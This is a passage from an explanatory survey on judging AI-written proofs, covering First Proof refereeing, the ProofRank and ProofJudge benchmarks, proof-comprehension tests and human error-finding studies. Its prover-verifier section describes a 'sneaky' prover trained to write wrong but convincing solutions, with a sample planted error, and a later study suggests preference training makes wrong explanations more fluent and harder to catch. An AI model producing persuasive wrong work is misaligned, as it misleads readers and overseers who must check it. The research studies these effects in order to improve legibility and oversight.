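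All the referees were specialists, and some of their reports compare the AI solutions with the human one, so they were unusually well prepared to follow the proofs. Their poor marks for exposition are convincing because a text that frustrates such readers will probably be harder for others. Their good marks are weaker evidence that a graduate student could follow a proof. One referee called ProofCouncil's flawed solution to Problem 10 "not really understandable except to the limited number of experts" in the area.

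The batches are also hard to compare. According to First Proof, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly in October than in June. For ProofCouncil, this is true only if it scored seven in June, but its solutions received six passing ratings. The seventh must be Problem 6, which it never answered. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved that problem, because its base model did. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best June score as "six or seven", while the team's paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), excludes the problem from its analysis.

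Between June and October, the maximum length of the human proofs also rose from eight pages to twelve, the penalty for wrong answers took effect, and an average mark replaced the four ratings. The models changed too. The higher scores are consistent with the rapid progress on other tests, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from better models. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two batches.

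Scores from outside the official test need even more caution. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that their harness, Ansatz, completed nine of the ten problems in each of the two graded batches. AI models accepted those solutions, but First Proof's referees did not mark them. LLM judges often pass proofs that experts fail, so Ansatz's score is not comparable with ProofCouncil's. First Proof's next official batch, planned for the first half of January 2027, will change the format again by testing open-weight and closed systems separately.

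## ProofRank: comparing proofs that are all correct

Expert refereeing like First Proof's would be far too slow to compare a dozen models on hundreds of problems. *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, by Petrov, Dekoninck and two colleagues, introduces ProofRank, a benchmark that automates the comparison. ProofRank discards incorrect proofs, then compares the rest on properties such as wordiness and the amount of calculation. These measurable properties are proxies for qualities that are hard to measure.

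### Filtering out incorrect proofs

ProofRank contains 382 competition problems in algebra, geometry, combinatorics, number theory and calculus. Each has a short final answer, but the team prompts models to write a complete proof that explains every step and skips no calculations. The team left out the easiest questions from several contests and any problem for which it found no public human solution.

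GPT-OSS-120B filters solutions for correctness in two stages. It first checks whether the final answer matches the known one, then whether the proof is complete, meaning that each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. A system's accuracy is the share of problems for which its solution passes both checks.

The second check is weaker than a full test of validity, because the team told the model to judge only whether the proof gives enough detail. A proof that explains a false step at length could therefore pass if its final answer is right. To estimate how often the filter makes mistakes, the team compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's on 200 solutions and examined the 17 disagreements by hand. The filter was wrong in 13, which gives an accuracy of 93.5% if the two models were right whenever they agreed. In ten of the 13, the filter had accepted a proof that omitted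 an important step. Checking only the final answer would have been much worse, since it matched GPT-5.4's verdict on just 73% of the solutions.

### Five measures of quality

*Conciseness* depends on how much of a proof is padding. GPT-OSS-120B shortens each proof p as much as it can without changing the argument, which produces a shorter version p̃. The proof's compressibility is the ratio of the two word counts:

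> C(p) = |p| / |p̃|

A score of 2 means half the words could be cut. Two proofs tie if their scores differ by less than 10% of the larger score; otherwise, the proof with the lower score wins. Only English words count, so a page of formulas adds nothing to a proof's length.

Suppose model A writes 600 words that shorten to 400, and model B writes 500 words that shorten to 200. Their scores are 1.5 and 2.5, and the relative difference is

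> (2.5 − 1.5) / 2.5 = 0.4

Model A wins even though its proof is longer, because a smaller share of it is padding. If shortening had cut B's proof only to 320 words, B would have scored about 1.56 and tied with A.

ProofRank measures *computational ease* and *cognitive simplicity* with an LLM judge, again GPT-OSS-120B, which compares two correct proofs of the same result. For computational ease, the judge picks the proof that would take longer to follow line by line because of its notation, algebra and bookkeeping. For cognitive simplicity, it picks the proof with the less obvious central idea, the more specialized tools or the harder combination of ideas. The less demanding proof wins each comparison.

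The two valid proofs that 6 divides n³ − n show why ProofRank separates these measures. The table of remainders needs more calculation than the argument from consecutive integers, so it should rank lower on computational ease. But it is also more routine, so it could rank higher on cognitive simplicity even though it explains less.

*Diversity* measures how many different approaches a model takes. Each model solves a problem four times, and GPT-OSS-120B groups the solutions by technique. If Pⱼ is the share of a model's solutions in group j, the entropy of the distribution is

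> H = −Σ Pⱼ log Pⱼ

The entropy H is 0 when all four solutions use the same technique. With natural logarithms, it is 0.56 for a three-to-one split, 0.69 for an even split between two techniques, and 1.39 for four different techniques. The set of solutions with the higher entropy wins the comparison. The team used only the 119 problems for which human solutions fell into at least three groups.

*Adaptivity* is the ability to prove a result by a requested method. A teacher might need this to avoid giving a sixth-grader a geometry proof that uses complex numbers. The test has 445 problem-technique pairs, all taken from human solutions. A proof succeeds if it passes the correctness filter and the requested technique is central to it.

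### From comparisons to ratings

ProofRank compares two models on a problem only if both solved it correctly. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings. Each model a has a strength βₐ, and its probability of beating model b is

> P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βₐ − β_b + γ))

The term γ accounts for an LLM judge's tendency to favour a proof because of its position in the prompt. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The published rating, 400β + 1200, resembles a chess rating but has a different scale, so a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 73% rather than 91%.

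For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a conciseness rating of 1973 and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 165. The difference of 1,808 points corresponds to a difference of 4.52 in β. Ignoring γ, DeepSeek-V4-Pro should win

> 1 / (1 + e^−4.52) ≈ 0.99

or 99% of comparisons.

Weaker models solve fewer and generally easier problems, which could distort the ratings. To test this, the team repeated the analysis on the 131 problems that at least nine of the 13 models had solved. The rankings barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.95 on every measure.

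### Accuracy and quality

The table shows eight of the 13 models, in order of accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
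| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 463 | 852 | 1096 | 1227 | 1314 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 1144 | 988 | 1266 | 1311 | 1049 |
| Qwen3.5 | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

Accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.89 with adaptivity, which is unsurprising because an attempt must be correct to count as adaptive. Its correlations with the other four measures are only 0.2 to 0.4. With 13 models, correlations of that size could reflect no relationship or a fairly strong one. But Qwen3.5 was the least accurate model and still did well on computational ease, partly because it looked for elegant ideas in geometry where other models calculated with coordinates.

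The rankings in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* don't show a general trade-off between quality and correctness. All the correlations are positive, and the three most accurate models have the top ratings on every measure except diversity. An earlier abstract of the paper reported "significant trade-offs" between the two, but the better evidence for a trade-off comes from changing what a single model is asked to do.

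The models differ most in conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions, compared with 1.4 times for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both Gemini models in the table often restated the goal, defined steps in great detail and repeated the result before giving the final answer. The exact ratio depends on which model shortens the proofs. Grok 4.1 Fast cut more from the proofs than GPT-OSS-120B did, but the resulting ranking was nearly the same. Some of the length also comes from the prompt, which told models that a judge would mark them down for unexplained steps.

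The 13 ratings for cognitive simplicity are close together. The highest and lowest are only 242 points apart, so the top model would beat the bottom one in about 65% of comparisons. The models' ideas may be about equally difficult, but an inconsistent judge would also make the ratings similar. Qwen3-8B, a small model that the team added as a weak baseline, solved only 8.1% of the problems but still scored 1324, almost the same as GPT-5.4.

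Models also choose different methods from people. On average, 24% of their correct solutions used a technique that did not appear in the human solutions the team had collected. For GPT-5.4's geometry solutions, the figure was 47%. Much of the difference came from calculation with coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers, which also made AI-written geometry proofs hard to mark at the 2026 USAMO.

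### Asking for shorter proofs

The ratings describe what models do by default. To test how easily a user could change this, the team retested 11 models with added instructions that pushed a model towards one end of a measure. The table gives the median change in the relevant rating and in accuracy, along with the largest fall for any model. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Instruction | Change in rating | Change in accuracy | Largest fall in accuracy |
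|---|---|---|---|
| Use simpler ideas | +66 | −1.8 | −14.7 |
| Use more sophisticated ideas | −262 | −1.1 | −11.8 |
| Calculate less | +250 | −2.3 | −13.4 |
| Calculate more | −181 | +0.5 | −13.4 |
| Be concise (mild) | +634 | −5.5 | −15.6 |
| Be concise (strong) | +1,114 | −10.9 | −31.7 |

Nearly every model moved in the requested direction, and the rankings mostly stayed similar. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell the most in each of the first four rows. Since it fell by over 11 points under every instruction, including opposite ones, something other than the requested style may have lowered it.

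Requests for brevity reduced accuracy the most. The strong request lowered it by a median of 10.9 points because models left out difficult steps or asserted them without proof. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, fell 31.7 points, from 93.4% to about 62%. The mild request produced 57% of the strong request's median gain in conciseness with half the loss of accuracy.

Models did not always lose much accuracy when asked for more concise proofs. Under the mild request, GPT-5.4 gained 1,170 points on conciseness and lost only 0.1 points of accuracy, so it could evidently remove padding without removing steps. Gemini 3 Flash became 5 points more accurate under the strong request.

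The strong request for brevity also dropped the mild one's rules that a proof must be self-contained and must not skip calculations. Yet the standard instructions for the completeness check state that the model was told not to skip steps, and that the judge should assume it cannot prove any step it skips. Unless the team changed those instructions for this experiment, the judge held the shortest proofs to rules that the models had not been given. Some of the 10.9 points may therefore reflect gaps that an expert could easily fill, rather than steps the models could not prove.

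### Putting the incorrect proofs back

ProofRank filters proofs with a correctness gate, which gives a proof no credit for other qualities unless it is valid. To measure the gate's effect, the team recalculated every rating except adaptivity with the incorrect solutions included.

The five most accurate models lost points in 18 of their 20 ratings, while the other eight gained in 26 of their 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 375 points on conciseness and 376 on computational ease. Step 3.5 Flash, which had solved only 34.3% of the problems, rose by 303 and 326 points respectively and ranked first on computational ease. Many of its incorrect solutions were short, high-level arguments that were easy to follow. The student's check of six values of n³ − n would gain points for the same reason.

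Checking the final answer removes only part of this distortion. When the team kept every solution with a right answer, complete or not, 50 of the 52 changes in rating were in the same direction as before, and 39 of them were smaller. Gemini 3 Flash gained even more than it had with no filter, so the solutions that raised its rating most were those that reached the right answer without justifying it. The same effect probably still distorts the main ratings slightly, since most of the filter's known mistakes were accepting incomplete proofs.

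### Two proofs about rooks

One problem shows how hard it can be to say which of two correct proofs is simpler. The task is to find the largest number of rooks that fit on a 2025 × 2025 grid if no rook attacks four others. A rook attacks only the nearest rook in each direction along its row and column. Filling every border cell gives 8,096 rooks, each attacking at most three others. The hard part is proving that no arrangement has more.

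GLM-5 matched each interior rook with an empty border cell. An interior rook can't have other rooks on all four sides, so in at least one direction every cell up to and including the border is empty. No two interior rooks are matched with the same cell, so there are at least as many empty border cells as interior rooks, and the total number of rooks can't exceed the number of border cells.

GPT-5.4 used a count instead. Suppose m rooks occupy r rows and c columns. A row with k rooks contains k − 1 neighbouring pairs, which contribute 2(k − 1) attacks. Over the whole grid this gives 2(m − r) attacks along rows and 2(m − c) along columns. Each rook makes at most three attacks, so the total number of attacks "missing" from this maximum is

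> 3m − 2(m − r) − 2(m − c) = 2r + 2c − m

Rooks in the top occupied row have nothing above them and together account for at least two of the missing attacks. Rooks in the bottom occupied row account for another two. (If there is only one occupied row, it has at most 2,025 rooks.) So 2r + 2c − m is at least 4, and m is at most 2 × 2025 + 2 × 2025 − 4 = 8,096.

Of the two people who compared these proofs for the team, one considered GLM-5's more conceptually complex and the other chose GPT-5.4's. GLM-5's matching argument uses a lot of formal notation, while GPT-5.4's count requires the reader to keep an abstract quantity in mind. Which is harder depends on what the reader is used to.

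The two people agreed completely on another pair of proofs of the same result. They judged a 653-word proof by Step 3.5 Flash wordier than a 526-word proof by Gemini 3 Flash, but also more elegant and more insightful. They also found its ideas and calculations simpler, which made the longer proof easier to follow.

### How well the proxies match human judgment

To check the measures more systematically, three of the researchers and an outsider with olympiad experience compared pairs of proofs. Two verdicts scored 100% if they were identical, 0% if they were opposite, and 50% if only one was a tie.

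| Measure | Agreement between people | Agreement of ProofRank with people |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Computational ease | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% | 85.3% |

The LLM judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another on the two kinds of difficulty. The sample was small, though, and the outsider judged only 22 pairs on each measure. Comparing proofs in pairs worked much better than scoring each one from 0 to 10, which matched human preferences only about 66% of the time.

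The evidence for the conciseness measure is less convincing. People's agreement on which of two proofs was wordier was barely above the 50% expected by chance, and compressibility barely predicted their choices. Raw length did worse, at 42.3%. The team suggests this is because proofs are wordy in different ways. One might restate the problem and rename the same quantity three times, while another surrounds a two-line argument with filler. A fixed definition gives consistent results where human impressions vary, but it doesn't show that readers notice or mind what it measures. The models differ most on conciseness, the proxy with the weakest link to human judgment.

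Large differences are easier to see. On one geometry problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 987 words for essentially the same calculation that Gemini 3 Flash wrote in 491. Both annotators called the longer solution wordier and found the two equal in every other respect.

Even a perfect measure of conciseness would not show which proof is better. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* treats only adaptivity as having a preferred direction. An expert may want the shortest argument, while a novice or someone translating the proof into Lean needs the intermediate steps. Heavy calculation can hide the main idea but make each step easier to check, and a low score for cognitive simplicity may mean the proof contains an interesting new idea. The ratings can help a user choose a model for a particular purpose, but they don't support an overall ranking by quality.

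The researchers deliberately defined their measures without a particular kind of reader in mind. The annotators predicted which proof would take longer to follow, but nobody timed them or tested their understanding. The researchers propose separate comparisons by school students, undergraduates, teachers and research mathematicians, which would show how preferences differ between audiences. However, readers may not learn most from the proof they prefer.

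### Judging Lean proofs that already pass

Lean's kernel can screen formal proofs for correctness. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested whether LLM judges can assess the quality of such proofs. The test uses Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics in Lean, where human reviewers often send back valid contributions for improvement.

The judge gives each proof a score from 1 to 10 on five dimensions:

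- *library leverage*, or how well the proof uses results already in Mathlib
- *automation fit*, which concerns the use of Lean's automated tactics
- *structural clarity*
- *statement quality*, which includes whether a result is general enough
- *Mathlib conventions*, such as the rules for naming

A program combines the five scores into one. The judge can also run up to 20 commands to search Mathlib as it stood when the contributor submitted the proof.

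Caldwell collected 218 pairs of proofs, each consisting of a contributor's first version and the version that Mathlib accepted. The judge scored each version without seeing the other, and it agreed with the reviewers if it gave the accepted version the higher score. Of the six models tested as judges, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed most often, on 80.8% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash least often, on 63.5%. Guessing would give 50%.

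In one case, a contributor proved a result that Mathlib already contained, and the accepted version replaced the proof with a single line citing the existing result. The judge searched the library, found that result and marked down the first version on library leverage. A program that checks only formatting could not have found the duplication.

However, when Caldwell reran the same judge on the same proofs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed, depending on the model. ProofRank had abandoned separate numerical scores partly because they were noisy, so comparing the two versions directly might work better here too.

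The 80.8% also needs some caution because Caldwell used Claude Sonnet 5 to find test pairs whose two versions differed significantly, which may have favoured pairs with differences that model could recognize. The only baseline was guessing, so it is unclear how much better the judges did than a simple rule such as preferring the shorter proof. And because reviewers did not score the five dimensions, the test can't show whether a judge preferred the accepted version for the same reasons as the reviewers.

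Mathlib's reviewers also look for different things in a proof than a reader who is trying to learn why the theorem is true. A one-line citation is easy to maintain and avoids duplicating work, so it deserves a high score for library leverage. But a reader who doesn't know the cited result has to look it up and read its proof to find the explanation.

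## Experiments with human readers

A comprehension test measures what people can do with a proof after reading it, which ProofRank does not. Researchers in mathematics education have developed such tests to assess how well students understand ordinary proofs. Very few studies have tried anything similar with mathematics written by AI.

### Seven kinds of question

*An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) divides the understanding of a proof into seven facets and proposes ways to test each one. It builds on an earlier model for proofs in school geometry. Some facets concern single statements, while others concern the whole proof.

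A prose version of the earlier proof that 24 divides n³ − n for odd n can illustrate all seven:

> Let n be an odd integer. Then n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1). One of these three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8. Since 3 and 8 have no common factor, 24 divides n³ − n.

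| Facet | Sample question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | What does "24 divides n³ − n" mean? | n³ − n = 24k for some integer k. |
| Logical status of statements | Does the proof show that n is odd, or assume it? | It assumes it, because the theorem is only about odd n. |
| Justification of claims | Why is n − 1 or n + 1 a multiple of 4? | They are consecutive even numbers, and every second even number is a multiple of 4. |
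| Main ideas | Summarize the proof in one sentence. | Factor the expression into three neighbouring integers, then find a 3 and an 8 among their factors. |
| Structure | Which two parts of the proof could change places? | The arguments for 3 and for 8, since neither uses the other. |
| Transfer of the method | Show that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3. | p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1). Both factors are even, so 8 divides the product. Since 3 does not divide p, it divides one of p's neighbours. |
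| Examples | Follow the proof for n = 7. What goes wrong for n = 6? | In 6 × 7 × 8, 6 is a multiple of 3 and 6 × 8 is a multiple of 8. For n = 6, the neighbours 5 and 7 are both odd. |

Questions about main ideas and transfer can also distinguish between two valid proofs. Readers of a proof that tabulates the twelve odd remainders on division by 24 could justify every line, but if asked about p² − 1, they would probably just make another table.

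### From questions to a test

Even sensible questions need to be validated before they make a reliable test. In a later project, researchers set out to develop and validate tests for three proofs from an introductory proof course. According to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, they started with open-ended questions based on the 2012 model, interviewed a small sample of mathematics majors as they answered, and used the answers to develop the tests further. Such interviews can show whether students interpret a question as intended and uncover misunderstandings that an expert might never think of.

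Teachers have used the model too. *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, describes a set of multiple-choice questions for a third-year course in analysis. The mean score was around 75%, and according to the post, the students found the questions quite hard. But the score doesn't show how much they learned from the proof, because some of them might have known the answers already. A control group that answered the same questions without reading the proof would help to show how much students already knew.

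In *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, Davies (2020) instead used a single task, in which people summarized a proof they had in front of them and judges compared the summaries in pairs. Davies found this method reliable and valid, and argues that proof comprehension in early undergraduate mathematics has only one dimension. If that is right, a single score is enough to rank students. Separate questions are still useful for comparing proofs, because the main idea may be unclear in one proof, while another may omit the reason for a step.

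### Where experts disagree

Many comprehension tests ask readers to find a mistake or decide whether an argument is valid. To score the answers, researchers need to know which are correct, but experts sometimes disagree about this, even in elementary mathematics.

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from different standards rather than oversights. Those who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it. That makes sense, since someone who rejects a proof can usually point to a particular gap in it.

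Most proofs are less contentious. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but considered both atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently. They strongly agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. This result is consistent with the high agreement among olympiad graders, who also see mostly standard methods.

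Opinions about the quality of a proof depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein had mathematicians assess one proof and found widespread disagreement about its aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. *As Thurston Says* reports that the proof came from a book of famously neat proofs and that 112 mathematicians rated how accurately each of twenty adjectives described it. The mathematicians fell into three groups based on their answers. One rated the proof highly for everything except intricacy, another considered it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the third gave it low ratings throughout. Neither field nor career stage explained the differences.

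In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) found extremely high agreement among 38 mathematicians who compared several proofs of the same proposition, judging only how well each explained the result. People may find it easier to say which of two proofs explains more than to rate a single proof on a scale, just as ProofRank's LLM judge did better comparing pairs than scoring proofs out of ten.

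A reader's verdict can also depend on who they think wrote the proof. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians assessed six arguments presented as the work of either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates. Their judgments of identical arguments changed with the stated author. A fair comparison of human and AI proofs should therefore hide whether a human or an AI wrote each proof, but First Proof's animal names hid only which AI system wrote each solution.

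### Could readers spot the program?

In *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) tested whether readers would notice that a program had written a proof. Their program solved elementary problems by imitating the steps of a human mathematician and used fixed templates to turn each step into sentences.

At first the sentences were acceptable individually but did not form a coherent text. For example, the program wrote that x was in the set A and then began the next sentence with "Since A is open and x ∈ A". A second stage removed such repetition, so the sentence began "Therefore, since A is open".

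One of the problems was to prove that the intersection of two open sets is open. A set is open if, for every point in it, the set also contains all points within some positive distance of that point. Suppose x is in two open sets, A and B. Then A contains every point within some positive distance η of x, and B contains every point within some positive distance θ of x. Both sets contain every point within the smaller of these distances, so their intersection is open.

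Ganesalingam and Gowers asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to write proofs for five such problems, without telling them why. They added the program's proofs and posted all 15 on Gowers's blog, with the three proofs of each problem in random order. Readers commented on the proofs and rated their clarity and style. To keep the responses independent, Gowers published no comments until the experiment was over.

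Nobody suspected that a program had written any of the proofs. Readers criticized all three writers, but for most problems they preferred the human versions. One complaint was that the program's proofs included detailed steps for finding the right distance, whereas a human author would usually just state the distance and show that it works. Ganesalingam and Gowers planned for later versions of the program to produce both a polished proof and an account of how it was found. A student might learn more from the account, although blog readers found such detail irritating.

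In a second post, they revealed that a program had written one of the proofs for each problem and asked readers to guess which. Voters could say they were certain, unsure, or had no idea. Each problem received at least 300 votes, and the first received more than 1,000. About half the voters identified the program's proof correctly, compared with the third expected from random guessing among three proofs. Slightly under half of those who were right said they were certain. The undergraduate's proof always received the second most votes, and a surprising number of voters were certain of a wrong answer.

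The program ended every proof with "we are done", which helped people identify it, as many readers noticed that exactly one proof of each problem ended that way. Ganesalingam and Gowers had left the phrase in because they wanted the prose to be acceptable, not impossible to tell from a human's. They didn't know how many voters were mathematicians, especially after a popular technology site linked to the poll and the number of votes doubled within hours.

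The experiment showed that a program could write short proofs that readers would accept as human work. It did not test whether readers understood these proofs better or worse than human ones. Voters who recognized "we are done" learned something about the author without having to follow the mathematics. Passing as human is even weaker evidence of a proof's quality now that language models can write invalid proofs in excellent mathematical prose.

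### Training a model to be easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to train models from the GPT-4 family to write solutions that readers can check more accurately. By legibility they meant how easily someone can check a solution. Their problems were school word problems with numerical answers, so the solutions were short calculations rather than proofs of theorems.

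In *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, OpenAI researchers first trained a model only to get the answer right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when assessing these solutions as they did with less optimized ones.

The alternative was a game between two models. A *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover has two roles, which depend on its prompt. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Training proceeds in rounds:

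1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and, after the first round, from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier.
3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's examples. Both models go back to their starting state, and the next round begins.

The sneaky prover keeps finding weaknesses in the verifier, and the next verifier learns from them. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that convince a stricter verifier.

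In the most successful version, the reward depended on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for that batch of solutions:

> If V′ > 0, the reward is V′ when the solution fits the prover's role and −V′ when it does not.
> If V′ ≤ 0, the reward is −1.

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to one problem and the verifier scores them 5, 3, 2 and 2. The average is 3, so only the first has a positive V′, which is 2. That solution gets a reward of 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. The other three each get −1 even if they are correct, because a solution has to be convincing as well as correct.

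One sneaky solution shows how small a planted mistake could be. Two flatmates are painting rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, and they split the bill equally. The sneaky prover added up the areas correctly, then wrote that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25 and rounded this up to 4 gallons. The rest of the calculation was consistent and gave $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and pay $75 each. Another late solution that got a high score from the verifier contained a more obvious error, stating that November has 11 days.

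The method worked when training the verifier had taken between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. When it had taken only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were weak and hard to read. The method also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover, with solutions that were accurate but not very legible.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

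Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people. They randomly assigned solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training, worked for at most four hours and got no feedback. The team excluded four contractors who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments in all.

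As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, the prover's solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and it solved substantially more problems than that model. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people.

There is much less evidence that people also found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge as training went on. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

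In the main experiment, Kirchner and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but told the contractors to judge the solution and not the answer. A contractor who rejected a right answer because its derivation was bad would have been marked wrong. This limitation may not matter much for school arithmetic, where a right answer usually comes from a sound calculation, but it would matter a great deal for olympiad problems.

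The 45-second time limit also restricts what the experiment can show. In that time, a person can check a few multiplications but can't learn a new method or work through a difficult lemma. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy under time pressure is one of many possible measures of legibility.

### Paying for legibility

The legible model gave more wrong answers than the one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the other model. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a *legibility tax*. They suspected that their method had exaggerated it, because a single text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions for readers.

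Kim and Lee tested a version of this idea with smaller models, again on school word problems. They trained a solver for accuracy, then a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and it lost reward for making a wrong answer convincing.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| One model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |
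| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |

Kim and Lee reproduced the tax and then almost eliminated it. They note that their single model's low score may also be partly because it could not reason privately before writing its solution. Current models do much of their reasoning before they write an answer, so developers today would be unlikely to face such a large trade-off.

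Kim and Lee did not test human readers, so it is unknown whether people find the translated solutions easier to follow. They observed only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds. The translator could also keep the solver's answer while replacing its derivation. This would be harmless to a reader who only needs a good argument for the answer, but a serious problem for one who wants to know whether the original argument was valid. The same problem arises when an LLM silently repairs a proof while dividing it into modules.

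### Finding mistakes in AI-written solutions

Two more recent studies tested how well students could find mistakes in AI-written solutions. Both used short problems with definite answers.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to judge ten solutions each to school word problems. One solution was correct and nine had a planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a contradiction. Some students read plain text. Others saw the same reasoning one step at a time with coloured highlights, as lines of simple code, or as a graph with arrows between the quantities.

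| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The verdict column is weaker evidence than it looks because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected all of them without reading would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. Students who saw the graph located the wrong step much more often than those who read plain text. This is better evidence, because a reader can't reliably find the wrong step just by being suspicious of everything.

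The differences in time between individual formats were not statistically significant. The paper reports the same value of the test statistic for verdicts, wrong steps and time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. The large difference in locating errors is still plausible, because a graph shows which quantities each step uses, while readers of plain text have to work that out themselves.

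In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people judge answers. They gave 19 undergraduates competition problems with answers from an AI model, half of which were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight others with one. The students were right 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The difference is about four judgments out of 152 in each condition, which is far too small to show that explanations do harm, but the results give no sign that they helped.

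These students had passed a placement test and could often work out the answers themselves. A reader who cannot solve the problem depends much more on the explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that explanations did raise the accuracy of LLM raters that had no chance to reason first, from 55.0% to 84.8%.

For a larger comparison, the team therefore used LLM raters, whose verdicts agreed moderately well with the students'. The most accurate models tended to write explanations that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, especially when the answer was wrong. For one model, the team looked at wrong answers that raters had accepted before seeing any explanation. At one stage of training, the explanations led raters to catch 71.7% of these errors. After further training on which answers people or models preferred, the figure fell to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this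 training makes all explanations more fluent and so removes clues that would reveal an error.

In mathematics, it helped raters when a solution was compared with other attempts at the same problem and rewritten to bring out any inconsistencies. This gave them new information about where the solution might be wrong. Rewriting the explanations in a different style did not help. Automatic measures of clarity may therefore be misleading, since a proof can become clearer in style without becoming easier to check.

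### Testing what readers learned

Finding an error shows that a reader has followed one part of an argument. Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) tested more of the seven facets in *Explorable Proofs*. Their system uses AI to translate a written proof into Lean, then links the two. A reader can choose a number, see the result of each step for that number and trace which earlier steps each step depends on.

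Sixteen computer science undergraduates each studied one pair of theorems with an interactive system and another pair with an ordinary written proof and a chatbot. They had 15 minutes for each pair and later answered questions from memory. On four questions about each pair, scored from 0 to 3, they averaged 2.59 with the interactive system and 1.67 with the written proof and chatbot. The scorer did not know which tool each student had used.

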